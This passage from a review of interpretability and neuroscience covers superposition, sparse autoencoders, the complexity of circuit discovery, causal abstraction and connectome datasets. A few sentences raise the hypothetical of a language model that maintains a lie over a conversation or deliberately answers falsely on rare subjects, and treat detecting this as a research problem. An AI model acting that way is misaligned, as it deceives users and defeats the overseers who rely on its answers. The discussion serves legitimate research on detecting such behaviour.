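They then ablated units one at a time, holding each unit's activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network did on images it had not been trained on. In the two larger networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, a set of units that detect the same pattern in different places. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for nearly all of this correlation, and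 later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, highly selective units were no more important than unselective ones.

The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about many classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class in general. The results were similar.

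Barrett and colleagues asked what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity does not. Research on pruning, in which engineers delete units to make a network smaller, offers a partial answer. The total size of a unit's weights, ignoring their signs, is a good guide to how much removing it will harm the network's performance. But we learn nothing about what a unit does from knowing that its weights are large.

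The result also depends on how one tests for importance. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe a study that confirmed the finding for single units. Ablating several units cumulatively, however, suggested that selectivity is beneficial. Removing one unit does little harm if many others carry the same information. Another study found that units strongly selective for the *orientation* of edges did matter more than others, so the result may be specific to class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues had noted that they did not test selectivity for simpler features.

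Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units in order to learn, because it removes them only after training. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises class selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they found in follow-up work that more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool a classifier), while less selective ones were more robust to natural distortions. The 2023 paper adds that class selectivity matters for learning during the early epochs, the first passes through the training data. A selective unit may therefore be important while the network learns but dispensable afterwards.

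### Three features in two units

Neither set of experiments explains why a unit would respond to things that seem unrelated. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic developed in 2022, this happens because the network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units.

Take two units and three features. Each feature gets its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees from the others:

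$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If the features have strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the activations are $h = x_1f_1 + x_2f_2 + x_3f_3$. A later layer can read feature $i$ by computing $f_i \cdot h$. Because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, each feature adds its full strength to its own readout and subtracts half its strength from each of the other two. *Rectification*, which turns negative numbers into zero, then removes some of this interference.

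| True strengths | Readout | After rectification |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0, −0.75) | (0.75, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The readout is perfect when only one feature is active. When two equally strong features are active, each reads at half its true strength. If one of the two is half as strong as the other, the weaker one reads as zero. When three equally strong features are active, all three read as zero.

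The scheme therefore works only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually absent. If each of three features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are present in only about 1% of the cases where any is. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57%. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles, so each pair of features interferes much less than in this example.

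In this example of superposition, the first unit rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3. The second rises with feature 2, falls with feature 3 and does not respond to feature 1. Counting the second unit's positive and negative sides separately, as Cammarata does for Qwen3-32B, would give one meaning on each side. A unit can therefore have one meaning per side even when there is superposition, at least in a case this small.

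Interpretability researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts *polysemantic*. He and colleagues list polysemanticity and mixed selectivity together as an issue that both fields share. Superposition is one possible cause of polysemanticity, and it differs from mixed selectivity in several ways:

| | Mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | An observation about how single neurons respond | A hypothesis about how a population stores features |
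| What the cells or units share | A few task variables, chosen by the experimenter | Very many features, which the researcher has to discover |
| Dimensions | More than the variables alone would need | Fewer than there are features |
| Combination | Nonlinear: the response to a pair is not the sum of two separate responses | Linear: the directions add up |
| Several present at once | The normal case, and the one where mixing helps | The damaging case, because features interfere |

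Mixed selectivity and superposition have almost opposite effects on readout. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* describes mixed selectivity as a way for a population to carry several variables with minimal interference between their readouts. In superposition, fitting in more features causes interference. One system could do both, by expanding a few variables that it needs in combination and compressing many others that rarely occur together.

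A polysemantic unit does not establish superposition. Barez and colleagues, who treat superposition in large language models as unproven, cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such units arose even though there were no more features than units.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap in this way, a researcher needs a method for separating them. The best-known one descends from a model of vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of small patterns from which one could build any patch of a natural photograph by adding up only a few. The patterns that they obtained resembled the edges that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to, though nobody had told the program to look for edges. The model is called *sparse coding*:

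$$h \approx Dz = z_1d_1 + z_2d_2 + \dots + z_md_m, \quad \text{with few } z_i \text{ different from zero}$$

Olshausen and Field used a patch of an image as $h$. Interpretability researchers instead use a list of activations, such as those from one layer of a language model, and treat the columns $d_i$ of the dictionary $D$ as candidate features. The dictionary has more columns than $h$ has numbers.

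Traditional methods search for the best $z$ separately for each $h$, which is too slow for the volume of activations that a language model produces. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that computes $z$ in a single step and then rebuilds the activations from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{in}h + b_{in}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{out}z$$

In the basic version, $\sigma$ is rectification. The columns of $W_{out}$ form the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average, over a large body of text, of

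$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets its importance relative to the first. Penalising the number of nonzero entries would be preferable, but a small change in a weight usually doesn't change that number, so training would have no indication of which way to adjust the weight.

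Penalising the size of the $z_i$ instead of the number that are nonzero has side effects. The autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making every $z_i$ small and every $d_i$ long, so designers usually fix the length of each $d_i$ at 1. The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If the activations contain a single feature of strength $s$, the autoencoder minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. With $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, $z$ is 0.9. Newer designs avoid this *shrinkage*. A top-$k$ autoencoder, for instance, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on size.

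The single step can also make the encoder less accurate, as the example of three features in the plane shows. Given the right dictionary and the activations for $x = (1, 1, 0)$, a method that searches for the sparsest non-negative combination will find both features at nearly full strength. A one-step encoder that uses the readouts from the table outputs each at half strength. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because no one-step encoder with rectification is exactly right for every case with one or two active features. The errors are smaller when the dictionary elements overlap less.

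### How far can one trust the dictionary?

Sparse autoencoders have produced features that are easier to interpret than single units, and manipulating some of them changes a model's behaviour. It is less certain that these features are the parts the network computes with, because sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable-looking features from random networks.

An autoencoder may not recover the true dictionary, because its training objective can favour a different one. Suppose that $f_1$ and $f_2$ often occur together. Their sum has length 1, so a dictionary with an extra entry in that direction can represent the pair with a penalty of 1 instead of 2. The autoencoder may then learn one combined feature where the network has two.

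Barez and colleagues describe a similar effect, called *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" already represents its first letter. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that begin with S would miss such cases. Larger dictionaries also *split* features. A feature for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and another for river banks, which seems like an improvement, but other splits produce narrow detectors for particular words.

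Dictionaries of different sizes can give different lists of parts for the same network. Hu and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that dictionary features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Joshi and colleagues make the same point in terms of *identifiability*, meaning whether the evidence singles out one answer. A dictionary that reconstructs activations well from few features is one workable set of coordinates for them, but other sets may work as well.

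Dictionaries also change when researchers repeat the training with the same size and data but a different *random seed*, which determines such things as the initial weights. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, and rare ones vary most. This variation is awkward for safety research, because features such as signs of deception might be rare in the training text.

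Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that although individual features changed from one training run to the next, the *subspaces* they occupied recurred. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining certain directions. Two directions along a tabletop define its plane, but so do two others at different angles, so knowing the plane doesn't reveal which directions were used to define it. If this finding holds generally, a claim that some group of directions carries information about refusals would be safer, though less specific, than a claim that one particular direction is "the refusal feature".

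In the theory of classical sparse coding, researchers can identify the true dictionary entries, apart from their order and scale, if the entries are close enough to being at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues think that language models probably violate this condition, since many of their features are related. Researchers can fine-tune the model together with its autoencoder while pushing the dictionary entries towards right angles. This can make the features identifiable, but the resulting explanation is of the altered model, and the original may work differently.

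Another response is to choose the data more carefully. Joshi and colleagues describe *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, the autoencoder provably recovers the concepts that vary, though again not their order or scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the pairs.

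### Curves, circuits and trajectories

All of these methods assume that a feature is a direction. Joshi and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as a subspace, whether or not people can interpret it. Barez and colleagues count any geometric structure in the activations as a feature if it predicts a concept and affects how the model expresses it. They cite papers from 2025 and 2026 with evidence that some features do not fit a single direction, including some that form curves or surfaces.

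Cyclic concepts show why the shape matters. Suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Saturday both measure 0.62 along the direction that points at Sunday, so a researcher who looked only at that direction couldn't tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder might cover the circle with several entries, each active for a day or two, and each entry would look like a sensible feature. The network could use the order of the days to count forward from Friday, but a researcher would see that order only by plotting the entries together.

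Directions are still useful. Simple probes work for many concepts, and steering along a single direction often changes behaviour as intended. Barez and colleagues conclude that treating features as directions is an approximation that works in some settings. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of object as a hypothesis. A researcher could likewise check whether a group of related entries lies on a curve before naming each one.

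Researchers also have to choose which parts make up a circuit. In some circuits the nodes are attention heads or whole layers, as in a 2023 study of how GPT-2 picks "Mary" to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In others the nodes are features from a dictionary. A circuit of features may be easier to read, but its nodes can change whenever someone retrains the dictionary, whereas anyone can find the same heads again because they belong to the network's design.

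Most current methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token. Barez and colleagues say that it remains hard to identify and summarise the computations behind behaviour that extends over many tokens, such as maintaining a lie through a long conversation. A transformer has no loop like the one in the brain that holds the eyes still, but each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. An explanation of the lie would therefore have to follow the model's activity from token to token, through the text it has written, as neuroscientists follow the trajectory of activity in a looping circuit.

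## Can a trained network be explained at all, and would a theory of training help?

Once researchers have chosen what kind of part an explanation should describe, they still have to find the particular parts that carry out a behaviour. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Any subset of them could in principle be the circuit for a given behaviour, so there are $2^{144}$, or about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$, candidates. A computer that tested a billion billion candidates per second would need about 50 million times the age of the universe to test them all. For the ordinary units of GPT-2 XL, the number of possible subsets has more than 92,000 digits.

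A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard. There are more than $10^{249}$ ways to order 144 numbers, but a laptop sorts them instantly because a sorting program doesn't check most of the orderings. The researchers who explained how GPT-2 picks "Mary" also found a circuit among its heads without trying every subset. So it matters whether a similar shortcut reliably finds the right circuit.

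### Hard and easy questions about circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies complexity theory to this question. Complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for a large family of notoriously difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists for any NP-hard problem.

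"Finding the circuit" can mean several things, some harder than others. Suppose a network outputs yes when the contributions of three units add up to at least 2. On one input, unit A contributes 2, and units B and C contribute 1 each.

| Question | Answer in the example | Difficulty for one input |
|---|---|---|
| Which units, up to some maximum number, give the same answer on their own? (a *sufficient* circuit) | A alone, or B and C together | NP-hard |
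| Which small set of units changes the answer when removed? | A and B, or A and C; removing any single unit changes nothing | NP-hard |
| Does the answer survive the removal of any set up to some size, within a chosen region? | Yes for one unit, no for two | Hard in general, manageable if the region is small |
| Which units work on their own, and which one of them is a breaking point? (a *quasi-minimal* circuit) | A and B, with A as the breaking point | Efficient |

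In activation patching, it is NP-hard to find a small set of units whose activations, copied from one input, make the network give that input's answer on others. One of the oldest questions, which units respond to every picture in one group and to none in another, is easy to answer because a program only has to check each unit in turn.

If three units made fixed contributions, anyone could find the smallest circuit by keeping whichever contributed most. In a layered network, a unit's contribution depends on which earlier units the researcher has kept, so no single ranking of the units works. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit remains hard even in networks with few layers.

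They also distinguish circuits that must match the network on one input from circuits that must match it on all inputs. A circuit for one input is hard to find but easy to check, since a researcher can run it and compare the answers. Problems of this type can be rewritten as logical formulas, which existing programs often handle well in practice. A circuit for all inputs is hard even to check, because a network that takes 100 yes-or-no values has $2^{100}$ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version belongs to a harder class of problems, for which the same approach doesn't work. They think this partly explains why some circuits agree with the network on a test set but fail on other inputs.

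A researcher might settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest. The proofs rule out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest size, methods that come within any chosen percentage of it, and three kinds of method that use randomness or are allowed to fail occasionally. They do not cover a weaker guarantee that might satisfy many researchers, such as a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest.

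A quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find than a minimal one. A program can delete units one after another until the answer changes, then put the last one back. The remaining units give the right answer, and removing the restored unit breaks it. In the example, deleting C does no harm and deleting A does, so the program returns A and B, without detecting that B is superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a well-known automated method from 2023, which removes one component at a time if the effect on behaviour is small, is suited to this easier problem. That would explain why many published circuits contain superfluous components.

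### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness means that no efficient method works on every network, but a method could fail on networks designed to be awkward and still succeed on every network that training produces. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have an internal structure that makes circuits easier to find. They analysed the worst case because so little is known about that structure, and they think the evidence so far is against trained networks being easier. Circuits that current methods find often fail to reproduce the network's behaviour, contain unneeded parts, or vary widely with the task and the settings.

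This evidence is weaker than the theorems. For example, a circuit can be wrong because the researcher chose poor comparison inputs rather than because the search was too hard. The theorems also concern single units in networks without attention. They apply to the search for units inside transformers, which contain such networks, but not directly to a search among 144 heads. Still, they show that anyone who wants a guarantee has to make and state an assumption about trained networks.

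Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) extended the argument to brains in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, which considers explaining cognition from the details of its physical implementation. They concluded that even an approximate explanation would remain computationally hard to find if every practical obstacle disappeared. But they represented biological networks as general graphs, in which nodes can be connected in any pattern. Evolution and development presumably produce only a small and unusual subset of these graphs, so the reply about worst cases is at least as strong here.

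### Several explanations for one network

Even an exhaustive search may not identify a single explanation, because several can be correct. In the earlier example, unit A explains the network's "yes", and so do B and C. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks trained on Boolean functions, which turn a few yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to enumerate the possible explanations. As Sun and Toneva summarise the result, one circuit can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

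It is easy to see how this happens in a network with two internal units. The network should answer yes if exactly one of its inputs, $x$ and $y$, is 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x + y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x + y - 1), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

An output above 0.5 counts as yes.

| $x, y$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (yes) |
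| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 (no) |

The last step could be explained in two ways: the network outputs yes when $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ is not, or it outputs yes when exactly one of the two is active. These explanations differ only when $h_2$ is active and $h_1$ is inactive, which never happens when the network runs normally. A researcher can create this case by running the network on the input 0, 0 while setting $h_2$ to the value it has on 1, 1. The output is −2, which means no, so the second explanation is wrong.

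This kind of test leaves a second ambiguity about whether $h_1$ counts the inputs that are 1 or only indicates that at least one is. If the researcher records the output only as yes or no, both accounts make the right prediction for every possible exchange of activations. The exact output distinguishes them. When the researcher copies $h_1$ from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 0, 1, the output is 2, but it would have stayed at 1 if $h_1$ only indicated "at least one".

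Joshi and colleagues generalise this point. The available evidence narrows the possible explanations to an *equivalence class*, a group that no existing test can separate. A new kind of test may divide the group further. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is used for. For a researcher who wants to predict the network's answers, it makes no difference whether $h_1$ counts. In the three-unit example, the ambiguity could be dangerous. If someone found only the circuit consisting of A and disabled A to prevent an unwanted "yes", B and C would still produce it.

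Sun and Toneva's method compares networks without having to choose between candidate explanations, and they have also used it to compare tasks. GPT-2 predicted the next token in ordinary sentences and, separately, identified parts of speech from a few examples, such as "tree" being a noun. Across all tokens, agreement between the two processes was 0.48 on their scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was clearly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, but not when it was an article or preposition. If such results hold up, researchers could break next-token prediction into simpler tasks that they already know how to study.

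### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction, which tests an explanation by exchanging activations between runs, was meant to provide stronger evidence than a probe. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that evidence depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

When a variable such as a running total is spread over many units, the researcher needs an *alignment map*, $\varphi$, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. To replace the variable's value in one run with its value from another, a program applies $\varphi$ to the activations from both runs, replaces the chosen coordinates of the first with those of the second, and converts the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$. The network then continues from the altered activations. Researchers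 usually train $\varphi$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions, and usually restrict it to linear maps such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without it, *every* algorithm for a task matches *every* network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them in a list. This is true of all finite texts.
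2. In every layer, different inputs give different activations, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations can produce any desired output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

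Such a map should exist if every input leaves distinct activations. A sufficiently complicated $\varphi$ can then recover the whole input from them, as a lookup table would, and compute the algorithm's variable. After the exchange, $\varphi^{-1}$ can select activations that happen to lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

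A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would. In the first experiment, a small network received four lists of numbers and had to decide whether the first pair matched, whether the second pair matched, and whether those two answers agreed. The score was the share of exchanges after which the network gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. With linear maps, scores for two of the candidate algorithms dropped in the third layer, which seemed to indicate where the network kept the intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. The most complicated map scored over 80% even in a network with random weights. A third algorithm, which copied the first list, scored around 50% with every type of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map with too little capacity.

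They then used the "Mary" task with four Pythia language models. The candidate algorithm checks whether the person who acts in the second half of the sentence was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% on models of every size before any training. These untrained networks fail the theorem's fifth assumption, so in this respect the experiment is more worrying than the proof. For the largest model, a nonlinear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

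In a further test, the nonlinear map scored poorly when the names in the test sentences differed from those in its training sentences. It had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read word order from the activations.

Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps if there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who study probes have proposed several ways to do this, such as measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but they have not agreed on which is right. Sutter and colleagues also think that generalisation should play a central part, and the experiment with new names supports them. That test is easy to run and does not require anyone to decide beforehand how complex a map may be. But it is not proof, since a powerful map might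 learn a rule that works on new names but that the network itself does not use.

The result does not refute causal abstraction in general, because the linear version still holds. But that version assumes that features are linear, which now needs its own evidence. Sutter and colleagues find the linear map's progress during training suggestive, but admit that they cannot formally justify a conclusion from it. The linear map, too, sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

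### Explaining the training instead

The difficulties so far all come from trying to explain the trained weights. In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued for explaining a network through its architecture, objective, data and learning rule instead. All of these except the data can be described briefly, even when the network has billions of weights.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is beginning to emerge, which they propose to call *learning mechanics*. They point out that researchers know all four ingredients exactly and can measure every weight and error during training. They think networks are hard to explain because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. Their evidence comes from simplified cases with exact solutions, limits such as infinitely wide networks, simple laws relating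 a model's performance to its size, methods for separating the effects of training settings, and behaviours that recur across many networks.

One of the solvable cases is the *deep linear network*, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. It can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns differently. Suppose a two-layer network learns the properties of living things. The distinction between animals and plants affects many properties, so it forms a strong pattern in the data, while the distinction between canaries and robins affects only a few and forms a weak one. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits the data into independent patterns of this kind and gives each a strength $s$.

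Let $a$ be the weight with which the first layer passes on one pattern, and $b$ the weight with which the second layer does. The network has then learned the pattern with strength $u = ab$, and its error on that pattern is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$. If training moves each weight in small steps in the direction that reduces the error, the weights change over time according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

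If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, they stay equal, and so

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

where $u_0$ is the small strength at the start. This solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the starting weights do not mix the patterns. The table gives the share of each pattern that the network has learned, for a strong pattern with $s = 3$ and a weak one with $s = 1$, both starting from $u_0 = 0.001$. The last column is for a network with a single layer of weights that starts from zero.

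| Time | Two layers, strong pattern | Two layers, weak pattern | One layer, either pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The two-layer network learns the strong pattern almost completely before it makes much progress on the weak one. While $u$ is small, it grows roughly in proportion to $e^{2st}$, so a pattern three times as strong has three times the exponent. In the one-layer network, $u$ follows $du/dt = s - u$, so both patterns reach any given percentage of their final values at the same time. The order of learning therefore comes from depth and data together. One can predict this order without looking at the trained weights, and then check the prediction during training.

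### What a theory of training could give interpretability

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to support mechanistic interpretability, as physics supports biology. The results on complexity and alignment maps suggest two places where it could help. Adolfi and colleagues' theorems cover the worst case, while learning mechanics is meant to predict what happens on average in networks trained in practice. If training tends to produce networks with a particular structure, researchers could design search methods that exploit it. Sutter and colleagues lack a principled reason to prefer linear maps, and a theory that derived how networks store information from how they learn might supply one. Both are still hopes, since work on the solvable cases has not yet achieved either.

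The deep linear network also shows where this kind of theory stops. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the complete sets of weights in its two layers. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2R^{-1})(RW_1)$$

The right-hand side describes a network with different internal units but exactly the same outputs. The solution above gives the strength of the animal pattern at each moment, but not which units carry it. Two training runs with different random starts can learn the pattern at about the same time but spread it over their units in different ways. Finding out what a single unit does in one of these networks therefore still requires examining that network directly.

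Simon and colleagues accept this limit and even recommend it. They want a theory of coarse, aggregate quantities because they argue that a map as detailed as the territory would be useless. That is the right choice for many engineering purposes, but it works less well for questions about one circuit in one model. For example, two language models could have the same average error even if one deliberately gives false answers on some rare subject, because rare subjects hardly affect the average.

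In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) adds that each theory depends on its own simplifying assumptions. One well-developed theory covers extremely wide networks, whose features barely change during training. It can explain why training succeeds in such networks but may not explain how a network acquires features, which is what interpretability researchers most want to know. Zhao also notes that a scaling law, which relates a model's error to its size or its training data, can summarise results without giving a complete causal mechanism.

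This approach would be harder to apply in neuroscience. Neuroscientists know the brain's architecture only in part and still debate its learning rules, and it is unclear whether a brain has a single objective the way a training program does. A theory of learning might still reveal principles that hold for both brains and artificial networks, as Simon and colleagues hope. But testing it on an animal would require a record of the animal's experience, which neuroscientists rarely have.

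## Which data are missing?

Neuroscientists lack more than a record of an animal's experience. Their largest recent datasets describe a small piece of brain in detail, sample a whole brain sparsely, or map the wiring of a dead animal.

### The largest brain datasets

In 1979 Francis Crick cited the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. The MICrONS project came close to fulfilling it (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). The researchers showed videos to one mouse while filming neurons that glow when active, in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each. They then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, photographed most of them with electron microscopes, and used software to trace the cells and detect the synapses.

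The activity data leave out the inhibitory neurons, because only excitatory neurons carried the gene that makes them glow. The wiring data are also incomplete, because the software often loses track of axons, the thin fibres that carry a neuron's output, and people have to correct its work. They had corrected 1,433 of the about 84,000 neurons that the software and its users had separated. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so correcting the rest by hand would take hundreds or thousands of person-years. One thoroughly checked neuron had 1,412 output synapses, but only 365 of them led to neurons that the team could match to recorded activity.

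*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) sampled many areas instead. Twelve laboratories, working together as the International Brain Laboratory, trained 139 mice on the same task, in which a mouse earns a drop of water by turning a wheel to move a pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. They inserted 699 probes, thin needles with many recording sites, and detected 621,733 sources of spikes. Many of these sources mixed several neurons together, which left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or 108 per probe. Most recordings used two probes, so a typical recording followed only about 200 well-isolated neurons at a time.

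Researchers now have wiring diagrams, or *connectomes*, of nearly all of the fruit fly's central nervous system. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a female, and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the male map appeared in a journal in September 2026 and that the team plans to map young zebrafish next.

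| Dataset | Animals | Neurons | Synapses | Activity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues, mouse | 1 | About 75,900 recorded | 524 million | About 20 hours | Just under 1 mm³, in four visual areas |
| Meshulam and colleagues, mouse | 139 | 75,708 well isolated | None | 459 sessions, averaging 645 trials | 279 areas, sampled along the probes |
| Bates and colleagues, fly | 1 | 155,916 | Roughly 100 million | None | Brain and nerve cord, except some visual tissue |
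| Berg and colleagues, fly | 1 | 166,691 | 312 million receiving sites | None | Brain and nerve cord, except a few damaged edges |

A mouse brain has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly brain, according to *Connectomes*, a review of such maps (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026). A fly brain has about 140,000 neurons, so a mouse brain would have nearly 100 million. Each of the two mouse projects recorded less than 0.1% of those, and the neurons recorded for the brain-wide map came from 139 different brains.

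The fly maps are also less complete than their neuron counts suggest. Berg and colleagues could assign both ends to proofread neurons for 40.1% of the connections they detected. For the female, Bates and colleagues could identify the cells on both sides of 18% of synapses. Most of the loss is on the receiving side, where many sites lie on fragments that nobody has joined to a neuron. This may have little effect on conclusions about whole cell types, because Bates and colleagues found that the relative numbers of synapses between types agreed well with earlier maps. But if all the maps tend to miss the same kind of connection, comparing them would not reveal it.

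New instruments can record from more of the brain at once. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from 3,072 channels simultaneously with two probes, and used activity in more than 20 brain regions to decode the movements of licking mice. Each channel is a recording site, so the channel count doesn't give the number of neurons recorded.

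### What the worm's wiring left out

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Researchers published a map of their connections nearly 40 years ago, after a decade of tracing cells by hand on printed microscope images. If wiring were enough to explain behaviour, the worm should be the first animal that neuroscientists understand completely.

Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome* that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour remain incompletely described and that the functions of many neurons are still unknown. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* mentions proposed functions for almost all of the worm's 302 neurons, but a proposed function can be wrong or incomplete.

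Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how neurons affect one another, which the map leaves out. They switched on neurons with light while filming activity across the worm's head, and recorded which other neurons responded. They tested 23,433 pairs, measuring for each whether one neuron excited or inhibited the other, how strongly, and with what timing.

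The measured signals differed from predictions based on the anatomy. Randi and colleagues used mutant worms to trace part of the difference to signalling outside synapses, in which a neuron releases a chemical that affects cells it has no synapse with. *TWISP*, which describes a worm strain made for this kind of measurement, notes that signalling by peptides (short chains of amino acids) outside synapses also occurs in mammals. Even an error-free map of synapses would not show these routes.

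Other data are missing from every connectome. Kyllmann and Keesey point out that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into the strength of their effect on each other. If neuron A makes ten synapses on B and five on C, but each synapse on C has three times the effect of each one on B, then A influences C more, even though the map shows more synapses on B. A wiring diagram also omits how excitable each neuron is, how its synapses change with experience, and how the animal's internal state alters the circuit.

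Even so, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a September 2026 paper, says that certain structural features of the worm's wiring reliably predict how its neurons work together, especially in the circuits for locomotion, though it calls the relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved. An atlas of signals doesn't explain behaviour by itself either. Randi and colleagues measured the effects of switching on neurons from outside, but in a moving worm many neurons are active together, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

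### How well could any model do?

Neuroscientists often judge a model by how closely its predictions match recorded neural activity. To interpret a model's score, they need to know how well a perfect model would do, because neurons respond differently each time the animal sees the same thing.

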